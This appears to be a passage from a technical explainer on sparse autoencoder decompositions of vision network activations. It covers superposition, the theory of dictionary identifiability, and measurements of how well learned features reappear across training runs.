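# Stability of sparse feature decompositions in vision models

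## What a sparse decomposition of a vision network is

A vision network is a neural network that takes in an image and produces an output such as a class label. Each of its layers produces thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations, which nobody designed and nobody can interpret directly. A sparse decomposition approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large, fixed catalogue. Researchers hope that each pattern stands for one visual thing, such as a whisker, a brick texture, or the edge of a table. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained on the activations of a vision network that has already been trained.

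The catalogue comes from an optimisation that rewards accurate reconstruction, which does not guarantee a faithful account of the network. A second training run may produce a different catalogue. A pattern that looks like "dog" may respond to fur instead, or may stop responding when only part of the dog is visible. The vision network may not use the pattern at all. How serious these problems are depends on where the activations come from and what the optimisation has access to.

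### From an image to a grid of vectors

A convolutional network applies the same set of small filters at every position of the image. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* describes a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for the position in the image and one for the filter, or channel. The column of numbers at one position is called an activation vector. A layer with height $h$, width $w$ and $c$ channels gives $h \times w$ vectors of length $c$ for each image. In InceptionV1, a widely studied image classifier from 2014, such a vector can have around 512 entries.

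Each vector belongs to one position but depends on a much larger part of the image. The region of the input that can affect it is its receptive field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive its size by walking backwards from the output. Let $r_l$ be the number of positions in layer $l$, along one axis, that can affect a single output position, $k_l$ the width of the layer's filter and $s_l$ the step with which the filter moves. Then

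$$r_{l-1} = s_l\, r_l + (k_l - s_l), \qquad r_L = 1.$$

With two layers of filters three wide, the lower with a step of two and the upper with a step of one, a unit in the upper layer has a receptive field of 3 positions in the middle layer and 7 pixels in the image. The field grows quickly with depth. At the end of the network, it is 195 pixels across in AlexNet, an early network, 483 in ResNet-50 and 1,311 in Inception-v3, so in recent convolutional networks it usually covers the entire image. Pixels near the centre of the field have more paths to the output and influence it more. Luo, Li and colleagues found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) that the *effective* receptive field, which takes this difference in influence into account, has a Gaussian shape and fills only a fraction of the theoretical one.

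The vision transformer (ViT), described in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020), divides an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with $P = 16$ gives 196 patches, each with 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 colour values. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector (of 768 numbers in ViT-Base, 1,024 in ViT-Large), and the network adds a learned vector that marks its position. The network also prepends a "class token", an additional vector whose final state represents the whole image. Each patch's vector, called a patch token, then passes through all the layers and is the transformer's version of an activation vector.

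The network then alternates between a small network, the MLP, which changes each token on its own, and self-attention, which computes a weight for every pair of tokens and adds to each token a weighted sum of information from all of them. Self-attention has no filter width to limit its range, so a patch in one corner can affect the opposite corner in the first layer. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, measured how far the information travels by averaging the attention distances over 5,000 images. In the lowest layers, some attention heads (parallel units of self-attention) drew on nearby patches and others on the whole image. In the highest layers, all of them drew on the whole image. However, each block adds its result to the token instead of overwriting it, and even in the final block a token was most similar to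 the image patch at its own location.

A patch token combines information from its own small square of the image with information the network has brought in from elsewhere.

### From neurons to directions

An activation vector can be read one entry at a time, where each entry is a neuron. Many neurons in InceptionV1 have a simple description, but *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) also describes neuron 4e:55, which responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images that an optimiser generated to excite this neuron contain whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts side by side, which is evidence that the neuron is not detecting some subtle property that cats and cars share. Neurons that respond to several unrelated things are called *polysemantic*. They make it harder to trace how the network works, because a single connection between two neurons with five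 meanings each stands for 25 possible connections between meanings.

The same network contains a clue to the cause. A neuron in one of its middle layers detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer has no such clean car neuron, and the car signal is spread over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this *superposition* and explain it partly by geometry. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but for exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular. As long as cars and dogs seldom occur together, later layers can tell the two signals apart, and the network can represent both with fewer neurons.

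*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study of a small language model, proposes as a general hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. This works because only a few features are active at once. The idea, called superposition, is still a hypothesis, and the existence of polysemantic neurons does not prove it. The same study gives a toy example in which one on-off neuron helps predict which of four equally likely, mutually exclusive features is present. If the neuron fires for only one feature, the average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training would favour the polysemantic neuron even though there is no superposition.

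If features are combinations of neurons, finding a feature means finding a direction in the space of activation vectors, which is a fixed set of weights over the neurons. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (Gorton, 2024) gives an example of what such a search can find. One InceptionV1 neuron responds to object boundaries, with a preference for fur on one side. An SAE appeared to split it into a general boundary detector and a fur-specific one with the same orientation. Gorton presents this and similar cases, including additional curve detectors, as examples and does not argue for a systematic claim.

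### The dictionary-learning problem

Searching for directions by hand does not scale, so researchers pose it as an optimisation. Collect $n$ activation vectors of length $d$ as the rows of a matrix $A$. Look for a *dictionary* $D$ whose $m$ rows are the directions, or *atoms*, and for a matrix of codes $Z$ whose entry $Z_{ij}$ gives the strength of atom $j$ in vector $i$. The aim is

$$\min_{Z,\,D}\ \lVert A - ZD \rVert_F^2 \quad \text{under a constraint on } Z \text{ and } D,$$

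where the double bars with subscript $F$, squared, denote the sum of all squared entries. The constraint does the real work. Without it, one could take any invertible matrix $M$ and replace $Z$ by $ZM$ and $D$ by $M^{-1}D$; the product would stay the same, while every atom would be different.

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, show that several established ways of extracting visual concepts differ only in this constraint.

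| Method | Constraint | What happens to one activation vector |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | Each row of $Z$ has a single 1 and otherwise zeros | One cluster centre stands in for the whole vector |
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | Atoms are perpendicular and of length one, $DD^\top = I$ | A sum of at most $d$ atoms, usually all active, with either sign |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | $Z \ge 0$ and $D \ge 0$ | A sum of parts in which nothing cancels |
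| Sparse autoencoder | A small network computes $Z$ from $A$; at most $K$ non-zero entries per row | A few atoms out of a dictionary that can be far larger than $d$ |

K-means assigns each patch to a single cluster, which is too coarse for a patch that shows both fur and grass. PCA cannot represent superposition, because it never has more atoms than dimensions. Plain NMF requires nonnegative activations, which rules out most transformer layers. The SAE has none of these restrictions, and researchers can train it in batches on hundreds of millions of vectors. Fel and colleagues found that, on four large vision models, SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately at a given sparsity than variants of NMF that accept negative values, but the SAEs' dictionaries changed more from one run to the next.

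The weakness of an SAE's encoder is also an argument for using it. Finding the best sparse code for a given dictionary is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in general. Bricken and colleagues worried that a powerful iterative solver might recover features from the activations that the network cannot use. An SAE's encoder is about as simple as one layer of the network under study, so the next layer could plausibly extract whatever the encoder can, though this doesn't guarantee that the two extract the same features.

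### The SAE written out

For vision transformers, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use the standard ReLU version. For an activation vector $x$ it computes

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the atoms, and the entries of $f(x)$ say how strongly each is active. An atom together with this number is a *feature*. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

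$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert f(x) \rVert_1,$$

in which the last term, the L1 penalty, adds up the activations and so pushes most of them to zero. A larger $\lambda$ buys more sparsity at the price of a worse reconstruction.

The TopK SAE drops the penalty. It keeps the $k$ largest entries of the encoder's output for each vector and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK instead keeps the $n \times k$ largest entries across a batch of $n$ vectors, so a crowded patch can use more features than an empty one. JumpReLU gives each feature its own threshold and keeps only the values above it, unchanged. In *Beyond Semantics*, Ro, Choi and Kim (2026) train BatchTopK SAEs on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. For the smallest of their three CLIP models, the dictionary has 32 × 768 = 24,576 atoms, and an average of thirty are active per patch. Some atoms in a dictionary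 of this size tend to die, meaning that no input activates them any more. An auxiliary loss term revives them by training them to reconstruct what the live atoms miss.

A small example shows how the versions differ. Suppose activation vectors have two entries, the dictionary holds the atoms $a = (1, 0)$, $b = (0, 1)$ and $c = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the encoder takes the dot product of the input with each atom. For $x = (3, 4)$, the encoder returns 3, 4 and 5.

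- A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ keeps only the 5, and $5c = (3, 4)$ is exactly right.
- A ReLU SAE without biases keeps all three numbers, as none is negative, and produces $3a + 4b + 5c = (6, 8)$, which is twice too long.
- An encoder bias of −4 silences $a$ and $b$, but it also cuts the activation of $c$ from 5 to 1, and the reconstruction shrinks to $(0.6, 0.8)$. Training can compensate by making the encoder weights for $c$ 1.8 times larger, since 1.8 × 5 − 4 = 5. For an input of double the length the same weights overshoot and give 14 instead of 10.

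The vector $x$ also equals $3a + 4b$, but that solution needs two active features where $c$ alone is enough, so sparsity favours $c$. Sparsity doesn't always single out one solution. The vector $(1.6, 0.8)$ equals both $a + c$ and $1.6a + 0.8b$, each with two active features. The L1 penalty is lower for $a + c$ (2 against 2.4), but that doesn't establish whether the network built the vector out of $a$ and $c$.

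### Three ways to lose the object

The SAE method has little to do with objects, although its features often have the names of objects or their parts, such as "dog" or "wheel". People who say that the method "lacks context" can mean quite different things.

*Position-wise training* is the standard procedure. The reconstruction error is a sum over the rows of $A$, so shuffling the rows doesn't change it, and the optimisation doesn't use information about which vectors came from the same image or object. In practice, most positions are never sampled. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019), an earlier attempt to map what InceptionV1 represents, took one random position from each of a million images. *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability* (2020) also took one random position per image, rather than always the central one,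 to avoid biasing the sample towards whatever tends to be in the middle of photographs. Gorton took ten positions per image and favoured those with large activations; Ro and colleagues took four patch tokens. None of these procedures uses a mask (the outline of an object) or a class label.

*Cropping* is a different kind of change because it alters the vision network's input. Cropping out a dog's body changes the tokens on its head, even though the head's pixels stay the same. Ro and colleagues use this in a controlled experiment with two crops of one image, offset by one patch both horizontally and vertically. On a grid of 14 × 14 patches, the crops share 13 × 13 = 169 patches with identical pixels, so any change in a feature on these patches must come from the new strip of surroundings or the patches' new positions on the grid. Both change together, so the experiment cannot separate their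 effects.

*Patch-only reading* means naming a feature by looking only at the patches where it is most active, which is the usual method. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) point out in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* that self-attention mixes information from the whole image, so the active patch need not be the cause of the activation. They trace an activation back to the input patches that contributed to it. One CLIP feature, which they label "despair", was most active on a patch of floor in the background, but they traced the activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the image. Someone who looked only at the floor would have misinterpreted the feature. Among the first 100 features of each layer, such mismatches were rare before layer 9 and reached about 14% at layer 22. The researchers identified the mismatches by inspection, which they admit is subjective.

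An SAE trained on single positions may still capture information about objects, because the network may already have written context from other patches into each position's vector. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) tested for this in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* with a probe, a small classifier that takes two patch tokens from a frozen network and predicts whether they belong to the same object. On DINOv2-Large, a network trained on images without labels, the probe was 90.2% accurate, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". On MAE, a network trained to fill in hidden patches, it reached only 76.3%. So the information depends on how the network was trained, not just on the transformer design. A probe that first sorted each patch into an object class and then compared the classes did worse on DINOv2-Large, which suggests that the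 tokens hold more specific information than object class.

It is uncertain how much finer this information is. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, repeated the measurement at different distances. Accuracy on pairs from the same object fell from 97.5% for objects of two to four patches to 61.6% for objects of 64 patches or more. With DINOv3, the successor of DINOv2, the probability that the probe joined two patches of the same object dropped from 0.69 for the nearest pairs to 0.44 beyond fifteen patches, then levelled off. Singal found that the remaining signal depends more on the object's class than on the individual object. This suggests that a patch token holds a fair amount of information about its near surroundings and the kind of object it lies on, but rather less about which particular object that is.

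Large vision transformers produce a few *outlier tokens*, patch tokens of unusually large norm that tend to sit on uninformative background and hold almost nothing but context from the rest of the image. Earlier work summarised by Ro and colleagues found that these tokens are poor predictors of their own position or pixels but good predictors of the image's class. If the random sampling picks one from an empty bit of sky, the SAE receives a summary of the entire scene. It is not clear in any given case whether the SAE learns separate features for such context. Training favours whatever reduces the squared error, and a faint signal could end up in the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct.

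### Reproducible, meaningful, used

Suppose an SAE produces a feature that seems to represent dog ears. We can ask whether the same feature returns when the training is repeated, whether it really represents dog ears, and whether the vision network uses it. People often confuse these questions, but a good answer to one is surprisingly weak evidence about the others.

A decomposition can be reproducible without being interpretable. PCA returns the same components every time it runs on the same data, apart from ties and signs, but they need not correspond to anything a person would recognise. Interpretable features can also differ between runs. One run of a sparse decomposition might find a single feature for dog ears, while the next finds separate features for floppy and pointed ears. A person could recognise each of these features, but a measure that pairs up features from the two runs would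 record a mismatch.

A feature's meaning is hard to establish from a few images. Stevens and colleagues found a CLIP feature that was active on views of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana, and inactive on Machu Picchu and the Argentine flag. They then searched an SAE trained on DINOv2 and found a feature that also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet images that activated it most strongly showed lamps. If they had looked only at the pictures they chose, they would have concluded that DINOv2 had a concept of Brazil.

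The training objective does not measure whether later layers use a feature. An SAE is trained to reconstruct the activations, so a direction with large variance gets a place in the dictionary even if every later layer ignores it. Bricken and colleagues consider this an advantage, because effects on later layers can then serve as an independent check on a feature. In their view, a good decomposition lets one describe when each feature is active, the feature's downstream effects fit that description, and the features together account for much of what the layer does.

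The check itself is an intervention. Stevens and colleagues encode an activation vector, change one entry of $f(x)$ to obtain $f'$, decode the result and add back the original reconstruction error. The error terms cancel and leave

$$x' = x + W_{\text{dec}}\,(f' - f(x)),$$

so the edit moves the vector along one atom and leaves everything else alone, including what the SAE failed to capture. They then compare the network's output for $x$ and $x'$. If the output changes, later layers are sensitive to that direction. This is real evidence of a causal effect, but it does not show that the atom is a unit of the network's own computation. In an overcomplete dictionary the atoms overlap, and a push along one atom is also a smaller push along its neighbours, any of which could be the direction that matters.

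## When theory says the data fix a single dictionary

A single vector such as (1.6, 0.8) can have two equally sparse decompositions, but a large collection of vectors leaves much less freedom because one dictionary has to fit all of them. A dictionary is *identifiable* if the data and the sparsity assumptions allow no other, apart from changes in the order, sign or scale of its atoms. Two training runs on the same vision activations can end with different atoms and both be right only if the dictionary is not identifiable.

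### What the theorems require

Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, begin with the easiest case, in which every vector has one active feature. Suppose the data contain each of $m$ atoms once, no two atoms are parallel, and a second dictionary of $m$ atoms also reconstructs every vector from one active feature. Then each original atom is a multiple of some atom in the second dictionary. Two original atoms can't be multiples of the same one, since they would then be parallel to each other. The second dictionary is therefore the original, reordered and rescaled.

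With $k$ active features, a vector no longer points along any single atom, and the proof has to find the atoms indirectly. Vectors that use atoms 1 and 2 fill out a plane, vectors that use atoms 1 and 3 fill out another, and the two planes meet in the line of atom 1. For this to work in general, any $2k$ atoms must be linearly independent, so that two different codes with $k$ active features never produce the same vector. The data must also cover the possible combinations. It is enough to draw $k+1$ random vectors for every set of $k$ atoms, which makes

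$$(k+1)\binom{m}{k}$$

vectors in all. Any method that then rebuilds the data exactly, with at most $k$ active features each, has found the original dictionary.

For Ro and colleagues' smallest CLIP dictionary ($m = 24{,}576$, $k \approx 30$), the formula gives roughly $6 \times 10^{100}$ vectors. This is an upper bound on the number needed, and Hillar and Sommer point to experiments that succeeded with far less data. Still, no collection of images could be large enough for the guarantee to apply.

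Under stronger assumptions, far fewer vectors are needed. *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries* (Spielman, Wang and Wright, 2012) assumes a square dictionary with as many atoms as dimensions, no noise, and features that switch on independently of each other. If two features are each active on 5% of vectors, a mixture of the two is active on almost 10%. The true features' activations across the vectors are therefore the sparsest patterns that linear combinations of the data can produce, which identifies them. The number of vectors needed grows only as $n \log n$, which for $n = 768$ is about 5,100 times an unspecified constant. *Identifiability of Complete Dictionary Learning* (Cohen and Gillis, 2018) does not assume random codes. It requires on the order of $r^3/(r-k)^2$ vectors for $r$ atoms (about 830 for $r = 768$ and $k = 30$, again up to a constant), provided the vectors are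 well spread among the subspaces that the atoms span. Neither result covers a dictionary with more atoms than dimensions, which superposition requires.

Noise is less of an obstacle. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, extend uniqueness to vectors that the dictionary reconstructs only to within some error. They restrict rival dictionaries only in size, because a dictionary of unlimited size could store every vector as its own atom.

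These results concern which dictionaries fit the data, and training may not find one that does. Spielman and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that provably succeeds, but only when each vector has at most on the order of $\sqrt{n}$ active features, which is about 28 for $n = 768$. Hillar and Sommer leave the question of convergence open. Two SAEs can therefore disagree even when the data fix a single dictionary, if one or both of them missed it.

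### Features that an optimal dictionary can hold

The classical results start from data that a sparse dictionary really did generate. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, drops that assumption and asks which features can survive at an optimum of the L1 objective with nonnegative activations, whatever the data. Write $\bar z$ for the activations minus their averages, and $\cos\theta_d$ for the list of cosines between atom $d$ and the atoms of the dictionary. At an optimum,

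$$-\cos\theta_d \ \in\ \text{convex hull}\left\{ \frac{\bar z^{[i]}}{|\min_j \bar z^{[j]}|} \ :\ z_d^{[i]} = 0 \right\},$$

where $i$ and $j$ run over the data and the division is entry by entry. In words, the other features must still vary enough while feature $d$ is off. Two sparse, independent features pass at any angle between their atoms.

The features "dog" and "labrador" fail this condition. Whenever "dog" is off, "labrador" is off too, so the hull shrinks to a point and the condition holds only if the two atoms are identical. An optimal dictionary replaces the pair with features that exclude each other, such as "labrador" and "any other dog". So when a general feature vanishes from a larger SAE, the objective may be the cause, and the network could still represent the general category.

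Dorrell checked the condition on an SAE trained on GPT-2 small, a language model. On text like the SAE's training data, none of the roughly 14 million ordered pairs of its 3,700 active features violated the condition. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on program code. The condition is necessary but not sufficient, so a dictionary that meets it may still not be unique. The result shows that the features suit a particular distribution of data, so a dictionary trained on one set of photographs may fit another poorly.

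### Which conditions are doubtful for images

Independence is the hardest assumption to accept, because image features often occur together, as eyes do with fur and wheels do with car bodies. If two features always occur together in the training images, no method can separate them. Large samples help less than their size suggests, because patches from the same photograph share their surroundings. For example, a hundred patches of one lawn add little variety to the codes.

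A fixed bound on the number of active features is also questionable, because some patches contain more than others, and an outlier token may need far more features than any ordinary patch.

The independence condition requires that atoms not be too alike. Random atoms satisfy it with high probability if the number of dimensions exceeds a constant times $k \log(m/k)$. For the CLIP dictionary, $k \log(m/k)$ is about 200, and there are 768 dimensions. But visual features are hardly random directions. They come in families, such as edges at 40, 50 and 60 degrees, whose atoms may be close to one another, so they may not satisfy the condition.

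One older result on images is encouraging. Hillar and Sommer describe experiments in which dictionary learning ran on small photographic patches after a random matrix had compressed them to half their size. The atoms looked like noise, but correlating the activations with the original patches recovered the same edge-like patterns that dictionary learning finds in uncompressed patches. So at least for pixels, some sparse structure survives a drastic change of coordinates, though activations deep inside a network could behave differently.

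### Points on a circle

A family of similar features can defeat identifiability altogether, and a small example is enough to see how. Let the activation vectors lie evenly on a circle of radius one, and let a dictionary have $m$ evenly spaced atoms in the same plane, of which only the nearest one is active for each point. A point at angle $\theta$ from its atom has $\cos\theta$ as its best activation and $\sin^2\theta$ as its squared error. Since $\theta$ ranges evenly between $-\pi/m$ and $\pi/m$, the average error is

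$$E(m) = \frac{1}{2} - \frac{m}{4\pi}\sin\frac{2\pi}{m}.$$

The formula does not depend on the directions of the atoms. Rotating all of them together moves points near the edge of one atom's sector into the next, but the average stays the same. Two training runs can therefore settle on any two rotations. The disagreement is largest when the dictionaries differ by half the angle between neighboring atoms, which gives a cosine of $\cos(\pi/m)$ between matched atoms.

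| Atoms | Average error | Matched cosine, half a step apart | Matched cosine, average over random rotations | Correlation of matched activations, half a step apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.32 |
| 8 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.43 |
| 16 | 0.013 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.47 |

More atoms bring the cosine close to one, but the features do not converge, because matched features still pick out different sets of images. As the last column shows, matched features half a step apart are active together on only half of the points in either one's sector, and the correlation between their activations never rises above 0.5.

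Allowing more active features per point doesn't make the dictionary unique either. With two active features per point, four evenly spaced atoms reconstruct the whole circle exactly, and so does any rotation of them.

When the data lie on four separate rays, pointing up, down, left and right, at varying distances from the centre, four atoms along the rays give zero error with one active feature per vector. Turning all four atoms by 10 degrees loses 3% of every vector's squared length, and turning them by 45 degrees loses half, so the error does determine the atoms in this case. Dorrell trained a dictionary with room for thirty atoms on data of this shape and found that only four were ever active.

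This contrast fits Dorrell's more general result about wide dictionaries. For the vector (3, 4) from the earlier example, the L1 penalty falls from 7 to 5 when a single atom pointing in its direction replaces two perpendicular ones. With enough atoms, training favours one for each ray on which data lie. Four rays need four atoms, but a circle has infinitely many rays, so no finite dictionary is complete for it, and each larger dictionary can divide the circle differently. This happens because the data are continuous, not because they form a circle. If the points occupied only seven places on the circle, like the days of the week, seven atoms would again have fixed positions.

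Orientation is a continuous property of this kind. As an edge turns, its activation vector plausibly traces a closed curve with no natural boundaries between atoms. The data do determine the plane that contains the curve, and every rotated dictionary spans that plane. Atoms could therefore differ between training runs even when the subspaces they span agree perfectly, which can be measured by repeating the training. Block-sparse dictionaries build on this idea by using small groups of atoms as their units.

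Real data would rarely be spread perfectly evenly across directions. If the density of points varied smoothly, so that vertical and horizontal directions were one and a half times as common as diagonal ones, the error of four atoms would range from 0.16 when they point along the common directions to 0.20 when they point along the diagonals. The training objective would then favor one rotation, though only because some directions occur more often than others.

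Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, develop the argument for curved structures in general, which they call manifolds. An SAE can *capture* a manifold with a small, fixed group of atoms that spans the space around it, or *tile* it with atoms that each cover a stretch. They propose that learned dictionaries vary between runs because many different tilings are equivalent. In synthetic data with 48 known shapes, including circles, the result depended on sparsity. Capture worked best at about four active features, and with many more, redundant atoms covered the same places. In Llama 3.1 8B, a language model, SAEs of five designs all spread concepts such as temperature or calendar years over more features than the geometry required. These experiments show that tiling occurs in a language model, but the link from tiling to instability rests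 on the geometric argument, and the experiments did not measure it in vision models.

### The case for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue the opposite in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that a model builds its representations from $M$ sufficiently independent atoms, of which at most $K$ are active, with nonnegative strength, on any input. If the inputs also cover enough combinations of atoms, no dictionary that describes the representations exactly can use fewer than $K$ features per input, and an exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ features must use at least $2K$ of them on some inputs.

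Peng and colleagues use a "recovery principle" to explain how SAEs of different sizes can disagree. A dictionary that is too small recovers the most common atoms instead of inventing its own, and a larger one recovers the same atoms plus rarer ones. They illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for both. The word saves space until a tree appears alone, when the person needs a second word to cancel the pavement.

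To state the principle exactly, let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these probabilities over all atoms beyond the $m$ most common. A dictionary of size $m$ whose error is within a constant factor of the optimum recovers every atom with

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant $C$. The proof assumes that no atom depends entirely on another and that the strengths of the active atoms vary freely, with a probability density bounded from above and below. The guarantee is modest. If the atoms' frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$, it covers a number of atoms on the order of $\sqrt{m}$, so about a hundred in a dictionary of 10,000, leaving constants aside. SAEs recovered a much larger share in simulations.

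Three predictions follow. Peng and colleagues tested them with TopK SAEs on two models that turn a text into a single vector, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. They trained the SAEs on about 90 million texts, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms.

The first prediction is that many features of a small dictionary return in all larger ones. With 4,096 atoms, 72.6% of the Gemini atoms and 69.4% of the Nemotron atoms had a match with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each of the five larger dictionaries. The circle example shows that this threshold can be too lenient, since any two rotations of four or more evenly spaced atoms pass it. Matching by activations is a harder test, which a rotation by half a step always fails, but 59.7% of the Gemini features and 66.4% of the Nemotron features still passed at a correlation of 0.7. Between two Gemini dictionaries of the same size trained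 with different random seeds, 91.8% of atoms matched at 512 atoms, 87.0% at 4,096 and 54.5% at 32,768. At the largest of these sizes, 48.5% also had matches in both larger dictionaries, so enlarging the dictionary lost only slightly more matches than changing the seed.

The second prediction is that dictionaries trained on different data share the atoms that are common in both datasets. Between 26% and 59% of atoms matched across pairs of training sets, compared with at most 15% for PCA. PCA is an easy baseline to beat, because a small change in the data can rotate principal components with similar variances into each other. Stronger evidence is that features common in both sets were much more likely to match. But common features also give training more examples to learn from, so the atomic theory isn't the only possible explanation for this pattern.

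The third prediction is that a sufficiently large dictionary should contain both the general and the specific features in a hierarchy. For first letters of words, locations of cities and the classification of species, single features identified the categories best, on average, in the two largest dictionaries. Some general features, such as "begins with a", faded in medium-sized dictionaries and returned in larger ones. The dip for "a" disappeared when the smaller dictionaries could use as many active features as the largest ones, which suggests that the feature had split because the limit on active features was too low.

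That conflicts with Dorrell's conclusion about "dog" and "labrador", but the two theories concern different objectives. Merging a general feature into a specific one always lowers the L1 penalty, but it doesn't help a TopK SAE that is already within its limit on active features. Whether an SAE keeps general features may therefore depend on the type of SAE as much as on the network.

A true circle falls outside the atomic theory's assumptions. With nonnegative activations, it takes at least three atoms to cover a circle in a plane, and three atoms in a plane are always linearly dependent, whereas the theory requires any $2K$ atoms to be independent. Peng and colleagues reply that atoms with correlated activations can produce curved structure by themselves, and they found twelve month-related features that reproduce the shape of the calendar in the Gemini vectors. But months have names, which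 give a text model twelve natural places to put an atom, while the angle of an edge has no such natural places.

### What a vision test would need

Text embeddings can't settle this question for vision. Peng and colleagues suggest studying networks' internal activations next, which for images means the vectors at individual positions. Such a study would need dictionaries of widely varying sizes, with enough active features and several seeds at each size, because the agreement between seeds limits how much agreement any other comparison can show. It should match features by their activations as well as their directions. The training sets would have to differ by whole photographs, so that neighbouring patches don't end up in different sets. To measure how common a feature is, researchers should count images rather than patches, because one sky can fill a hundred patches. To study the hierarchies,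 they would need patch-level labels, such as outlines of dogs sorted by breed.

The two theories' predictions differ most clearly for edges shown at every angle. If orientation features are atoms, their preferred angles should match across independently trained dictionaries once the dictionaries are large enough. If they are tiles, the preferred angles should vary between dictionaries while the subspace stays the same. Agreement on vertical and horizontal could still come from how common those edges are in photographs, so the SAE should also train on activations from rotated photographs, with the vision network left unchanged. Preferred angles that turn with the photographs would point to the data as the cause, and unchanged angles to the network.

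## How much of a dictionary returns when training is repeated

Retraining an SAE is the most direct way to test whether its features depend on chance. The experimenter keeps the vision network and the activation vectors the same and changes only the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights. The hard part is deciding when a feature in the second dictionary matches one in the first. Researchers use three different measures, so a figure such as 0.54 or 30% is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

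### Measuring agreement between two dictionaries

The order of the atoms in a dictionary is arbitrary, so atom 17 of one run may correspond to atom 1,204 of another. A comparison therefore has to pair the atoms first. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total cosine similarity. The average over all pairs is the *matched cosine similarity*. For two dictionaries with $m$ atoms of length one, $d_1, \dots, d_m$ and $d'_1, \dots, d'_m$, it is

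$$S(D, D') = \max_{\pi}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos\big(d_i,\, d'_{\pi(i)}\big),$$

where $\pi$ runs over all ways of reordering the second dictionary. A value of 1 means that every atom has an exact copy. Fel and colleagues, who use this measure for vision models, define it so that an atom can also match the reverse of another atom. This can only raise the score. It is also generous to SAEs, whose activations are never negative, so that an atom and its reverse stand for different features.

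Another measure is the share of features whose cosine similarity to their partner reaches a threshold. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, pair the features of two SAEs twice, once by their atoms and once by their encoder weights. They count a feature as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosines are at least 0.7. The encoder weights determine when a feature is active, so this is a stricter test than comparing atoms alone.

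The last measure describes a single feature. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimate the probability that a feature reappears in an independently trained dictionary,

$$p_i = \Pr\Big(\max_j \cos(d_i, d'_j) \ge 0.7\Big),$$

by training many SAEs and counting how many contain a match. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Several features may share one match under this rule, but a one-to-one pairing gave them almost the same set of matches. The estimate needs many runs. A feature that reappears with probability 0.8 has only a 64% chance of turning up in both of two further runs.

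The average and the share can diverge widely, as four atoms are enough to show.

| What happened to the four atoms | Matched cosines | Average | Share at or above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two returned, two vanished | 1.00, 1.00, 0.08, 0.08 | 0.54 | 50% |
| All four have a mediocre match | 0.54, 0.54, 0.54, 0.54 | 0.54 | 0% |
| Three just pass the threshold, one vanished | 0.72, 0.72, 0.72, 0.00 | 0.54 | 75% |

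A cosine of 0.54 corresponds to an angle of 57 degrees, and an atom at that angle accounts for only 29% of its partner's squared length, so no feature in the second row has really returned. In the first row, half of the features have returned perfectly, and a researcher who knew which half could safely keep using them.

Any of these measures also needs a chance level. In $d = 768$ dimensions, the width of many vision transformers, the cosine between two random directions varies around zero with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{768} \approx 0.036$. The best match among $m = 2{,}000$ random atoms is larger, roughly

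$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{d}} = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 7.6}{768}} \approx 0.14.$$

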